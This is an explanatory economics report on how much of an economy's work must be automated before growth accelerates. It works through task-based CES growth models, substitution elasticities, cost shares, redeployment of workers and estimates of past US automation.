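# How much work must be automated before economic growth accelerates

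## What does it mean to say that a share of an economy's tasks is automated?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. To study its effect on growth, the yearly rise in a country's output, many economists treat production as a set of tasks. A task is a unit of work that production needs and that either labour (people) or capital (machines and software) can do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, give the example of making a shirt, which takes design, fibre extraction, spinning, weaving and dyeing, as well as accounting, marketing, transport and sales. The automated share is the fraction of tasks that capital does.

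That definition isn't enough on its own, because economists count the fraction in several ways that give very different numbers, and because the same fraction can raise growth a lot or very little, depending on how much each task relies on the others.

### Where the task model comes from

*Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) finds that only countries with high productivity adopt inventions that save labour but need more capital, because wages are higher there. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a machine does 10 units of a task an hour and rents for $50 an hour, while a worker does 3 units an hour. At an hourly wage of $20, the machine produces 0.2 units per dollar and the worker 0.15, so the firm automates the task. At a wage of $10, the worker produces 0.3 units per dollar, so the firm keeps the worker even though the same machine is available.

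Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, boil Zeira's model down to one line:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the general level of technology, and α is the combined weight of the tasks that machines do. If A grows at g percent a year, output per person grows in the long run at g/(1−α). Growth exceeds g because some of the extra output is invested in more machines, which raise output further. The larger α is, the more each round of investment adds to output.

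On this account, automation should keep raising both growth and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. But as Aghion and colleagues point out, both were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century. Acemoglu and Restrepo offered one explanation, a model in which tasks lie on a line and machines do everything below a threshold. Inventors can either move the threshold up or add new tasks at the top, where people have the advantage. If the two keep pace, the automated share stays constant however many tasks machines take over. As evidence that new tasks matter, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations whose job titles or tasks changed.

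Economists still disagree about how to count those new tasks. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) nets them out, so a rise in the automated share means a rise after allowing for new work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, instead keep the list of tasks fixed and add new procedures for doing them. Tilling the soil, for example, counts as the same task whether farmers do it by hand, with an ox and plough, or with a GPS-guided tractor.

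### How well one task makes up for another

Zeira's one-line formula contains a strong assumption about how tasks combine. The more general formula, which economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, makes the assumption adjustable. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, has an example that suits it: computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Call the amount of calculating C and the amount of deciding D, and give them equal weight:

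Y = (½·C^ρ + ½·D^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The substitution parameter ρ (rho) determines how well more of one task can make up for too little of the other. Many papers measure the same property with the elasticity of substitution σ (sigma), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, or equivalently σ = 1/(1 − ρ). For example, σ = 0.5 corresponds to ρ = −1, and σ = 2 corresponds to ρ = 0.5. At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes √(C·D), which is Zeira's case.

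The economy starts with one unit of each task, so output is 1. The table shows output as machines multiply the amount of calculating while the amount of deciding stays fixed (the arithmetic is the author's own).

| σ | ρ | 10 times the calculating | 100 times | Unlimited calculating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.16 | 10 | unlimited |
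| 2 | 0.5 | 4.33 | 30.25 | unlimited |

Output in the top two rows hits a ceiling because ρ is negative, so raising C to the power ρ means dividing by a power of C. At ρ = −1 the formula becomes Y = 2/(1/C + 1/D). As C grows, 1/C shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 2D. Even unlimited calculating therefore only doubles output, and raising it further requires more deciding.

Economists call tasks complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, every task is still essential, because output is zero if any task is not done at all, but enough of one task can make up for any partial shortage of another.

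A bottleneck task, which Jones calls a "weak link", is one whose scarcity limits total output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) compares an economy to a car in which only some parts could handle 300 miles an hour. Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk describe a chain of 20 links, in which making 17 infinitely strong may change little because the other three still break.

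Jones and Tonetti treat machines and workers as perfect substitutes within a single task, so a machine can replace a worker entirely. The complementarity is between tasks. They set σ at 0.3, drawing on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole. This value puts their economy in the top row of the table.

### Baumol's cost disease

Complementarity also affects how spending is divided among tasks. In 1967 William Baumol observed that the sectors with the fastest productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In the matrix example, with σ = 0.5, a tenfold rise in calculating makes a unit of it a hundred times cheaper relative to a unit of deciding. Spending on calculating therefore falls from 50 percent of the total to 9 percent, and a hundredfold rise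 cuts it to 1 percent. The rest goes to deciding, which people do. Aghion and colleagues see the same pattern in agriculture, whose share of output and employment has fallen towards zero, and in manufacturing in many countries. They argue that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Automation has the opposite effect, since spending on each newly automated task goes to machines instead of people. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent, but capital's share of income levels off at around one third, so people still earn about two thirds of income while doing almost none of the tasks.

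### What goes in the denominator

So a count of tasks and a count of dollars can differ enormously, and there are further choices to make.

The broadest count includes every task that people once did by hand. Jones and Tonetti had a language model list tasks for several sectors of the US economy and rate how automated each task was in each decade. The lists were limited to tasks that people could in principle do and that production needed both in 1950 and today. Exterior painting, for example, is on the list for motor vehicles even though robots now do it. With all tasks weighted equally, the automated share of tasks in US private business had reached 81 percent by 2023.

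A narrower count includes only the work people do today. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy from the research group Epoch AI, uses this count. Its documentation describes AI as gradually automating "tasks currently performed by humans". The count begins near zero because it excludes tasks already done by machine, such as threshing grain.

An even narrower count includes only cognitive tasks, the kind that someone could do remotely at a computer. Jones and Tonetti put these at about a third of US output, reasoning that labour receives two thirds of output and that perhaps half of that pays for cognitive work. That third is a cost share, the fraction of total spending that goes to a group of tasks, and cost shares are a fourth way of counting. At σ = 1 with equal weights, a group's cost share equals its share of tasks because every task receives the same spending, but the distinction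 matters a great deal when σ is below 1.

Estimates of how much work AI can do vary widely, even when researchers start from similar data, and one report can give very different figures depending on what it measures. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) found that AI could do all the work in only about 1 percent of US jobs, but 90 to 99 percent of the work in jobs that make up more than a quarter of employment. Measured by pay, it found that 40 percent of labour income was potentially exposed to AI, almost twice an earlier estimate by Acemoglu.

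All three of those figures concern work that AI *could* do. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, published in March 2026, compared this with the work AI actually does in American occupations, weighting tasks by the time people spend on them. In computer and mathematical jobs, a language model could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, while actual use of Claude, Anthropic's own model, covered 33 percent. The 94 percent includes any task on which a model, with extra software if needed, would at least double a worker's speed, which falls well short of doing the work alone. Those ratings are based on the language models of early 2023, which were far less capable than today's. The 33 percent counts only use of Claude and gives half weight to uses in which a person stays involved.

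The gap arises because laws, missing software, the need for human checks and, as in Zeira's model, price all slow adoption. *GATE* adds another cause by separating the share of tasks that AI can do from the number of "digital workers" available to do them. AI may be able to do a task while the economy has too few chips to run it at scale.

A hypothetical economy shows how much the counts can differ. It has 100 tasks, and people once did all of them. By the time AI arrives, older machines do 60 and people do 40, half cognitive and half physical. AI then takes over 8 of the cognitive tasks and could do 8 more that firms still have people do. Out of every $100 of spending today, $33 goes to the 60 tasks done by older machines, $3 to the 8 done by AI, and $64 to the 32 that people still do, at $2 each.

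| Base of the count | Machines do | Machines could do |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks people once did by hand | 68% | 76% |
| Tasks people did when AI arrived | 20% | 40% |
| Cognitive tasks people did when AI arrived | 40% | 80% |
| Today's spending, at today's prices | 36% | 52% |

Every figure in the table is correct. Someone who builds a model today and takes the 32 remaining human tasks as the base would add another pair, zero and 25 percent. Thresholds from different models therefore can't be compared until they are converted to the same base. For example, "30 percent automated" on the second row means 12 tasks out of 40, and on the first row the same economy is 72 percent automated.

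### A richer economy and a faster-growing one

"Growth accelerates" can mean a temporary or a lasting rise in the growth rate. Suppose a wave of automation makes a country 20 percent richer than it would otherwise have been, and then stops. Economists call this a level effect, meaning that output moves to a higher path and then grows at its old rate. If the trend is 2 percent a year, growth rises to about 3.9 percent a year when the gain is spread over ten years, or nearly 12 percent when it takes two, and then returns to 2 percent. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate, which requires something to keep improving or accumulating faster than before.

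US income per person has grown steadily since 1870, by about 2 percent a year, as Conversable Economist notes, even as electrification and the computer arrived. Total output has grown faster because the population has also grown. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts output growth at about 3 percent a year since 1947, against 2 percent for productivity. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* uses the higher rate as its baseline for acceleration, and describes growth at 2 to 20 times a historical average of about 3 percent, or roughly 6 to 60 percent a year.

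Income per person has grown at a trend rate of 2 percent a year, which doubles it in 35 years. Three higher rates are useful thresholds for judging acceleration. At 5 percent a year, incomes double in 14 years, and sustaining that rate would already be a clear break with American history. At 10 percent, they double in about 7 years. At 30 percent, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, they double in under 3 years. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) takes the 30 percent threshold from earlier work by Tom Davidson and defines it precisely: world output in a year must exceed 130 percent of its maximum in all previous years, so a rebound from a disaster doesn't count. A single very good year would still satisfy this definition, so a level effect can meet even the highest threshold if it arrives fast enough. One of the paper's three arguments for explosive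 growth relies on a burst of rapid automation that might prove temporary.

Zeira's formula gives a crude first estimate of the automation needed to reach each growth threshold. If technology improves by 1.2 percent a year, about the US average since 1950 in Jones and Tonetti's data, and machines do 40 percent of tasks, weighted by spending, then growth per person is 1.2/(1 − 0.4), or 2 percent a year, which matches the historical record. Growth of 5 percent a year would require automating 76 percent of tasks, 10 percent would require 88 percent, and 30 percent would require 96 percent (again the author's own arithmetic). These are long-run rates, and they hold only at σ = 1, where no task can become a bottleneck as long as people do at least some of it.

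## How much richer does an economy get when part of its work is automated?

Zeira's formula is not much help when σ is below 1, but we can still calculate how much output would rise if some share of the work became free. Two formulas do this, and their results can differ widely. If 90 percent of an economy's tasks became free, with σ at 0.3, one formula gives 2.7 times today's output and the other gives 27 times. They differ because they make different assumptions about what happens to the people and equipment that used to do those tasks.

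The matrix example shows this. At σ = 0.5, unlimited calculating only doubled output, but it left the person who used to calculate idle. If she switches to deciding and does it as well as her colleague, the amount of deciding doubles and output rises to 4.

### When the other tasks get no extra help

Jones and Tonetti work out the case in which she stays idle. They sort all tasks into two groups, the ones about to become free (F) and the rest (R), with weights a and b:

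Y^ρ = a·F^ρ + b·R^ρ

Because ρ is negative, F^ρ shrinks to zero as F grows without limit, and output becomes b^(1/ρ)·R. To get rid of the weight b, they use a standard result about competitive markets: before automation, the share of spending that goes to R equals b·(R/Y)^ρ. Call that share 1 − s, where s is the cost share of the tasks that become free. Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ turns the right-hand side into b^(1/ρ)·R/Y, which is new output divided by old output. Since 1/ρ equals −σ/(1 − σ), the result is

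gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This formula uses a cost share, which can come from ordinary economic statistics. Earlier papers stated similar results in terms of the fraction of tasks automated, which is hard to observe. For small shares, the gain is roughly s·σ/(1 − σ), so at σ = 0.5 it is about equal to s.

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP, the usual measure of a country's output). At σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent, the figure Jones gave in his May 2026 talk. At σ = 0.3, the value he and Tonetti had adopted in March, the gain is only 0.9 percent. The 2 percent share may be too low, because Jones and Tonetti support it with figures for the publishing industries, which include software companies but leave out the programmers whom banks and carmakers employ. But even with three times the share, the gain at σ = 0.3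 would be under 3 percent.

Cognitive work makes up a much larger share of the economy, about a third of GDP by Jones and Tonetti's estimate. Making all of it free and unlimited raises GDP by (1/(1 − 1/3))^(0.3/0.7) − 1, which they put at 18 percent (it is actually closer to 19). That is a surprisingly small gain from infinite productivity in a third of the economy, and it depends heavily on σ. The January 2026 version of the paper, ten weeks earlier, gave a gain of 50 percent, only because it set σ at 0.5 instead of 0.3. At σ = 0.75, output would more than triple.

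In Jones's published essay, as Conversable Economist reports it, cognitive labour now counts as half of the economy's inputs, and replacing all of it would raise GDP by 19 percent. For a share of one half, the formula gives 35 percent at σ = 0.3 but 19 percent at σ = 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) quotes for Jones and Tonetti's model in July. So it looks as though the headline figure has stayed just under 20 percent because the effects of a larger cognitive share and tighter bottlenecks (a lower σ) happened to cancel out.

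At σ = 1 the exponent becomes infinite, and making any task free, however trivial, would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti take this as a reason to think that σ is below 1. Their argument is reasonable, since spell-checking has been practically free for decades without making output infinite.

### When the freed workers move

The 18 percent figure is calculated as if a third of the economy's inputs went unused. Accountants, lawyers and programmers stop working, and no one hires them to do anything else. Jones and Tonetti call the calculation a warm-up exercise. If automation were very sudden, the figure might be close for the first year or two, but it is too low as an estimate of where the economy would settle.

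Erdil and Besiroglu go to the other extreme. Their economy has a single stock of inputs, I, which can do any task equally well. When tasks are complements it pays to spread the stock evenly, so every task gets I and output is also I (leaving out the general level of technology, which cancels). Then machines make all but a fraction f of the tasks free. The whole stock crowds into the tasks that remain, each of which now gets I/f:

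Y = (f·(I/f)^ρ)^(1/ρ) = I·f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

Written with σ, this is

gain = f^(−1/(1 − σ))

Every task costs the same in an economy this symmetrical, so the free tasks' share of costs equals their share of all tasks, and s = 1 − f. Jones and Tonetti's formula then becomes f^(−σ/(1 − σ)). Dividing the second formula by the first gives 1/f, the factor by which inputs to each remaining task have grown, so the whole difference between the two results is the gain from redeployment.

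The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level (the arithmetic is the author's own).

| Share of all tasks made free | σ = 0.3, workers idle | σ = 0.3, workers redeployed | σ = 0.5, workers idle | σ = 0.5, workers redeployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

"Free" is a much stronger condition than "automated". Combine harvesters automated threshing, but farmers still have to pay for them. The bottom right-hand corner would put the average American's income in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which suggests that machines would stop being free before incomes got that high.

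Jones and Tonetti include a term of the same form as the redeployment formula in their account of how American workers became more productive after 1950. As machines took over tasks, the workforce concentrated on fewer of them, so each had more labour. But when they consider a future in which 95 percent of tasks are free and people do the rest, they return to the smaller exponent, which gives a gain of 3.6 times at σ = 0.3. With redeployment, the gain would be 72 times.

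Redeployment matters most when tasks are hardest to substitute for one another. Suppose σ is zero, so that tasks combine in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If automation supplies unlimited left shoes but the workers who used to make them stay idle, output doesn't rise, because the extra left shoes have no match. If those workers make right shoes instead, output doubles. In general, when workers are redeployed, automation multiplies output by 1/f at σ = 0, where f is the share of work not automated, and the multiple can only be larger at higher values of σ.

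This undercuts one of Erdil and Besiroglu's remarks. They calculate a hundredfold gain when a tenth of tasks remain and ρ is −1, and suggest that values of ρ below about −2 would block massive increases in output. But with a tenth of tasks remaining, their formula gives a 32-fold gain at ρ = −2 and at least a tenfold gain for any value of ρ. A large gain could therefore be blocked only if one of their other assumptions fails (that inputs can go wherever they are needed, and that machines are unlimited) or if the remaining fraction, f, is larger. They admit that they have no good information about f, and that nothing in this argument requires it to be below 25 percent. At 25 percent, the gain is 7-fold for σ = 0.3 and 16-fold for σ = 0.5.

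### How much can really move

The truth has to be somewhere between the two formulas, if only because an accountant can become a nurse and a warehouse can't. Go back to the case in which cognitive work is a third of GDP. Let the displaced workers take up the other jobs that people do, while buildings and machines stay where they are. The labour going into those jobs doubles, and at σ = 0.3 GDP rises by 48 percent. That compares with 19 percent if the workers sit idle and 78 percent if every kind of input can spread out evenly. (This is the author's own arithmetic, and it assumes that a former lawyer is as good at roofing as a roofer.)

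In all the scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anthropic published, employment shifts out of cognitive occupations and into all the others. Cognitive wages grow more slowly than they would without AI, and other wages grow faster.

Moving workers can't increase the supply of some inputs. Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources. Suppose that 95 percent of today's spending goes on things that become free, and the other 5 percent on one thing that doesn't. At σ = 0.3, output rises 72-fold if that one thing is elderly care, because the rest of the workforce can move into it. If it is land, the supply stays fixed and output rises only 3.6-fold.

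So it matters a good deal what the last bottlenecks are. Bayesian Investor expects that after about 2030 they will mostly be limits such as energy rather than human labour, because general-purpose robots will be doing that work. On that view, σ between human tasks stops mattering, but the less generous formula would be the better guide to the remaining bottlenecks, at least until energy supply expands.

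Epoch AI's *Consequences of Automating Remote Work* gives much higher estimates for cognitive work. It considers full automation of the jobs that people can do remotely, which is close to what Jones and Tonetti mean by cognitive work. The economy doubles in the most conservative scenario and grows more than tenfold in an optimistic one, which the author thinks is more likely. Most of the difference between these estimates and 18 percent comes from σ, since the author argues that remote and non-remote work can substitute for each other quite easily.

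If the automated work makes up a third of GDP, doubling output requires an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.63 if the displaced workers stay idle, or 0.41 if they all move to other work. A tenfold rise requires about 0.85 or 0.82, respectively. These figures are the author's own calculations. Doubling is therefore plausible under fairly ordinary assumptions if people can change jobs, but a tenfold rise requires a high σ whether or not they can.

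### Why the last few tasks are worth the most

In both formulas, output is multiplied by a fixed factor each time the fraction of tasks not yet automated halves. With redeployment and σ = 0.3, that factor is 2.7. Cutting the remaining tasks from 2 percent to 1 percent therefore raises output by the same factor as automating the first half of all tasks.

In an economy with 100 tasks, making the first one free lets its workers spread out over the other 99, where they make little difference, and output rises by 1.4 percent. When ten tasks remain, making one free raises output by 16 percent. When two remain, making one free doubles the number of workers on the last task and raises output by 169 percent. If the displaced workers stay idle instead, the gains are smaller but still grow, from 0.4 percent to 4.6 percent to 35 percent.

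An economy can automate a large share of its work and still see a disappointing gain. With σ = 0.3 and full redeployment, it is 27 times richer when 90 percent of its work is automated and 720 times richer at 99 percent, so the move from 90 to 99 percent accounts for more than 96 percent of the total increase. Jones reaches the same conclusion in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, arguing that growth speeds up only once automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links, so the large gains come late.

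It also means that small disagreements about how many tasks machines will never do lead to very different predictions of the economy's size. At σ = 0.3, with redeployment, someone who thinks 1 percent of tasks will stay with people expects an economy ten times the size of the one expected by someone who thinks 5 percent will.

### From a level to a growth rate

Neither formula includes time, so turning these multiples into growth rates requires an assumption about how many years the automation takes. In January, Jones and Tonetti pointed out that their 50 percent gain from cognitive automation would add around 5 percentage points a year to growth if it arrived over a decade (nearer 4 with compounding), and just over 2 points if it took two decades. The Conversable Economist post predicts that changes of this kind will take a few decades.

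The next table shows annual growth in output per person if the gain arrives at a steady rate on top of a 2 percent trend, with σ at 0.3 throughout (author's calculations).

| What becomes free | Total gain | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive third of GDP, workers idle | 1.19 times | 3.8% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| 90% of all tasks, workers idle | 2.7 times | 12.6% | 7.2% | 4.0% |
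| 90% of all tasks, workers redeployed | 27 times | 42% | 20% | 8.9% |
| 99% of all tasks, workers redeployed | 720 times | 97% | 42% | 16% |

Growth in the third row ranges from explosive to less than 10 percent a year, even though what machines can do and how tasks fit together stay the same. A small gain that comes quickly can also add as much to annual growth as a huge one that comes slowly. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030. If that gain builds up over four years, it adds about 7 percentage points a year to growth, nearly the same as a 27-fold gain spread over 50 years.

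Erdil and Besiroglu say that their hundredfold gain would probably produce explosive growth unless it took much longer than a decade. If the economy would otherwise grow 2 percent a year, the gain would have to arrive within about 19 years. They concede that it could take longer, which is one reason they consider this argument weaker than their other two. The likely speed of automation can't be inferred from the level effect.

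Growth is unlikely to be even, because automating the last tasks raises output the most. Suppose machines make another 9 percent of all tasks free every year for ten years, with σ at 0.3 and full redeployment. Output rises 27-fold in total, as in the third row of the table, but automation adds 14 percent to output in the first year and 150 percent in the tenth. Anyone extrapolating from early growth would badly underestimate later growth.

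Faster growth doesn't last if some tasks always stay with people. In Jones and Tonetti's case where 5 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. They estimate that rate at half a percent a year, based partly on introspection. The country would then be several times richer than today but growing at a quarter of today's rate.

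## Why did growth stay near 2 percent while most tasks were automated?

American incomes have stayed on a 2 percent growth trend through 150 years of automation, "with no speed up in growth", as Jones puts it in his May 2026 slides. Machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and about four fifths by 2023. If growth depended on the automated share, it should have accelerated long ago.

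Growth may have stayed near 2 percent because, under the redeployment formula, each halving of the tasks left to humans raises output by the same factor. If every halving takes the same number of years, output grows at a constant rate as machines go from doing none of the work to half of it, then three quarters, then seven eighths.

### The growth equation

That formula treated machines as free and unlimited. Real ones are neither, so the full derivation has to put them back in. Suppose machines do a fraction β of all tasks and people do the rest. Capital K and labour L each spread evenly over their own tasks. A unit of capital can do m units of a task, and a worker can do h. Z stands for other productivity, which covers things like better-quality goods. Output is then

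Y = Z · [β·(m·K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)·(h·L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Aghion and colleagues use this formula with m and h fixed at 1, while Jones and Tonetti let both improve over time.

In a competitive market, labour's share of income, s, equals the labour term divided by everything inside the square brackets. Since the brackets equal (Y/Z)^ρ,

s = (1 − β)^(1−ρ) · (h·L)^ρ / (Y/Z)^ρ

Solving for output per worker, and replacing ρ with σ, gives

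Y/L = Z · h · (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ)) · s^(σ/(1−σ))

The factor containing β is the redeployment formula again, with 1 − β in place of f.

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, and an exponent multiplies the growth rate of whatever it applies to. Let x be the automation rate, the percentage of the tasks still done by people that passes to machines each year. Then 1/(1 − β) grows at x percent a year. If capital's share of income is steady, so is labour's, and the last factor adds nothing. That leaves

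growth in output per worker = growth in h + growth in Z + x/(1 − σ)

The growth rate of output per worker is the sum of the rate at which people improve at their tasks, other productivity growth, and the automation rate, x, divided by 1 − σ. At σ = 0.3, each percentage point of x adds 1.43 percentage points to growth.

At a given σ, automation's contribution to growth depends on the share of remaining tasks automated each year, not on β, the share already automated. With σ = 0.3, a country where machines do 30 percent of tasks and take over 5 percent of the rest each year gains 7.1 percentage points of annual growth from automation. A country where machines do 95 percent of tasks and take over 1 percent of the rest each year gains 1.4 points.

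The quantity and quality of machines have dropped out too, but the condition that capital's share is steady accounts for them. Each newly automated task needs equipment, which leaves less for the others. If investment and better machines didn't make up for that, machine work would become scarce and expensive, labour's share would fall, and the factor containing s would reduce growth. A steady capital share therefore means that investment and better machines have met the added demand.

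Capital's share of private business income in the United States has stayed roughly constant. It was 35 percent in 1950, 33 percent in 1975 and 2000, and 42 percent in 2023. Labour's share fell from 65 to 58 percent between 1950 and 2023, which takes less than 0.1 percentage points a year off growth (the author's own arithmetic).

### Steady growth with almost everything automated

Aghion and colleagues showed that nearly complete automation can coexist with steady growth in an October 2017 working paper, which became a book chapter in 2019. In their main simulation, people end up with two thirds of income and almost no tasks. The simulation starts with nothing automated and runs for 500 years. The number of workers stays constant, and machines never improve, so automation is the only technical progress. They set a constant automation rate at which concentrating workers on fewer tasks makes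 labour 2 percent more effective each year. Growth settles at about 2 percent and stays there as the automated share approaches 100 percent.

The economist Pascual Restrepo worked out a limit to this result. If automation is too fast for the rate of investment, capital's share rises to 100 percent. The growth equation then no longer applies, and growth depends on how quickly the economy can build machines.

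The simulation also assumes that technical progress only replaces workers and never improves the machines, which Aghion and colleagues concede seems too extreme. In a second simulation, they let general technology improve by 2 percent a year and choose the path of automation that keeps capital's share constant for 150 years. Growth then rises at an increasing rate instead of holding steady. This follows from the growth equation, because better technology tends to push capital's share down, and the automation rate must keep rising to hold that share constant. Steady growth therefore requires a steady automation rate as well as a steady capital share.

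Their third simulation alternates 30 years of automation with 30 years of none. It produces periods of slow growth with a high capital share, which they think look a little like recent American history. They chose the parameters to get that resemblance, so the simulation is more an illustration than a test.

In *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024) model an economy with balanced growth even though automation is far from complete. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary, this happens because automation raises capital's share of income while better machines lower it.

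Those two forces need not cancel. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines improve at tasks as they accumulate data. It finds that when tasks are complements, or only weak substitutes, the spread of automation outweighs the other force, and the economy approaches full automation as capital's share approaches 100 percent. The growth equation would fit such an economy during the decades when labour's share held up, then gradually stop fitting it.

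### Seventy years of American automation

Applying the growth equation to real data requires a value for x, which in turn requires a history of the automated share. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of all tasks in US private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The table gives the pace of automation in each period. Its last three columns are this report's calculations, with σ set to 0.3.

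| Period | Automated share of all tasks | Percentage points a year | Percent of remaining tasks a year (x) | Addition to growth, x/(1 − σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1975 | 33% to 55% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1975–2000 | 55% to 72% | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 2000–2023 | 72% to 81% | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The share of tasks automated each year fell by more than half, but each newly automated task added more to growth than the last because fewer human tasks remained. If the economy had 100 tasks, machines took over a little more than one a year around 1950 and about one every three years by 2023, and both rates added about the same amount to growth.

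Over the whole period, x averaged 1.7 percent a year, which at σ = 0.3 adds 2.4 points to growth. Output per unit of labour, adjusted for the small change in labour's share, grew by 2.3 percent a year. That leaves −0.1 points for people getting better at their tasks and other productivity growth combined. When Jones and Tonetti simulate the future, they split this into +0.5 points for people getting better at their tasks and −0.6 points for other productivity growth.

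Jones and Tonetti find that people hardly improved in 70 years, but the statistics they use already exclude the gains from more schooling. A worker with a better computer doesn't count as a better worker in their model either, because the computer is doing its own tasks. They ask how much better a college graduate today would be than a 1950 graduate at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer, and suspect the answer is not much. The −0.6 is harder to explain. They mention that the allocation of resources among firms may have worsened, but the number is only the remainder needed to make the sum add up.

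The leftover term absorbs any error in x or σ, so the equation fits American history by construction, which is a weakness of the whole exercise. The equation also doesn't fit individual periods very well. American productivity growth slowed markedly after the early 1970s, even though the measured automation rate was, if anything, higher over the next 25 years.

Comparing sectors is a slightly better check. The next table uses Jones and Tonetti's figures, in percent a year, for agriculture from 1950 to 2021 and for the other sectors from 1987 to 2017.

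| Sector | Automation rate (x) | x/(1 − σ) | Growth in output per unit of labour, adjusted | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail trade | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Agriculture | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.9 | −0.5 |
| Software | 3.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Computers | 4.2 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |

Sectors that automated faster mostly grew faster, which is encouraging, but there are only five sectors. Computers fit less well, since automation leaves 9 of their 15 percentage points of growth unexplained. Automating the factories that make computers explains only part of why computers improved so much.

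Another piece of evidence doesn't rely on the measured shares. When economists attribute productivity growth separately to capital and to labour, American capital seems to have become less productive by 1.0 percent a year since 1950, as Alwyn Young documented in 2025. Automation can explain this apparent decline, even though machines have improved, because the same capital has had to cover more and more tasks.

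### How a chatbot measured the automated share

The shares come from ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a report. Jones and Tonetti call this approach a "heroic measurement". They had considered hiring research assistants to read the literature on each industry, but thought the work would take too long and that different people would apply different standards.

Jones and Tonetti's slides for a January 2026 talk, *Past Automation and Future AI*, describe the procedure as consulting a "world-class specialist historian" on each industry, with the language model as the historian. Each industry's list had 150 tasks, and a partly automated task got a percentage. Jones and Tonetti told the model to use empirical sources about the industry and to ignore economic theory. For farming, they also told it to consider what fraction of farms had adopted each machine. They used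 Google's Gemini as a check, and they plan to repeat the exercise many times to find out how much the answers vary.

The model weights tasks equally because it represents a task's importance through how productive people and machines are at it. That works in theory, but the number of tasks on a list depends on how its author divides up the work. Splitting an automated task such as "bookkeeping" into five entries while leaving "managing the factory" as one raises the automated share without any change in the factory.

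The lists include only tasks that existed in 1950, so they leave out repairing computers and any other human work that has appeared since. If these new tasks should be counted, the net automation rate was lower than 1.7 percent.

In the January 15 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimate the key "weak link" in their results, which is a fair warning.

The effect of automation on output depends on how much labour each newly automated task frees, but x only counts tasks. If 100 people work on 20 tasks, an average of five per task, automating a task that occupies eight of them frees more people for the other 19 than automating one that occupies two. Jones and Tonetti therefore also assume that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks that remain.

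They base this on Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that what is hard for people tends to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Human vision and walking were refined over millions of years of evolution, but the ability to do long division was not. When tasks are complements, the ones people are bad at require the most workers, so if machines are good at those tasks, the most labour-intensive work is automated first. The argument is plausible, and Jones and Tonetti say that future work could test it. If it holds, automation contributed at least 2.4 points. If firms instead began with tasks that needed little labour, it contributed less.

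### Where the gain comes from

According to the growth equation, automation accounts for more than all of the growth in output per worker. Yet Jones and Tonetti also prove that the act of automating a task adds nothing to productivity, provided that wages and technology change smoothly. Both results hold because a firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine quickly improves.

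To measure how quickly, Jones and Tonetti turn to total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more capital and labour don't explain. It grew by 1.2 percent a year in private business between 1950 and 2023, and they split it up as follows:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in h + growth in Z + capital's share × (growth in m − growth in h)

The first two terms come to −0.1. Capital's share averaged 35 percent, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to make up the rest. Across the sectors studied, this gap ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers. At 3.6 points a year, a machine that only just matched a worker's cost when it took over a task would double its productivity relative to the worker's in about 20 years.

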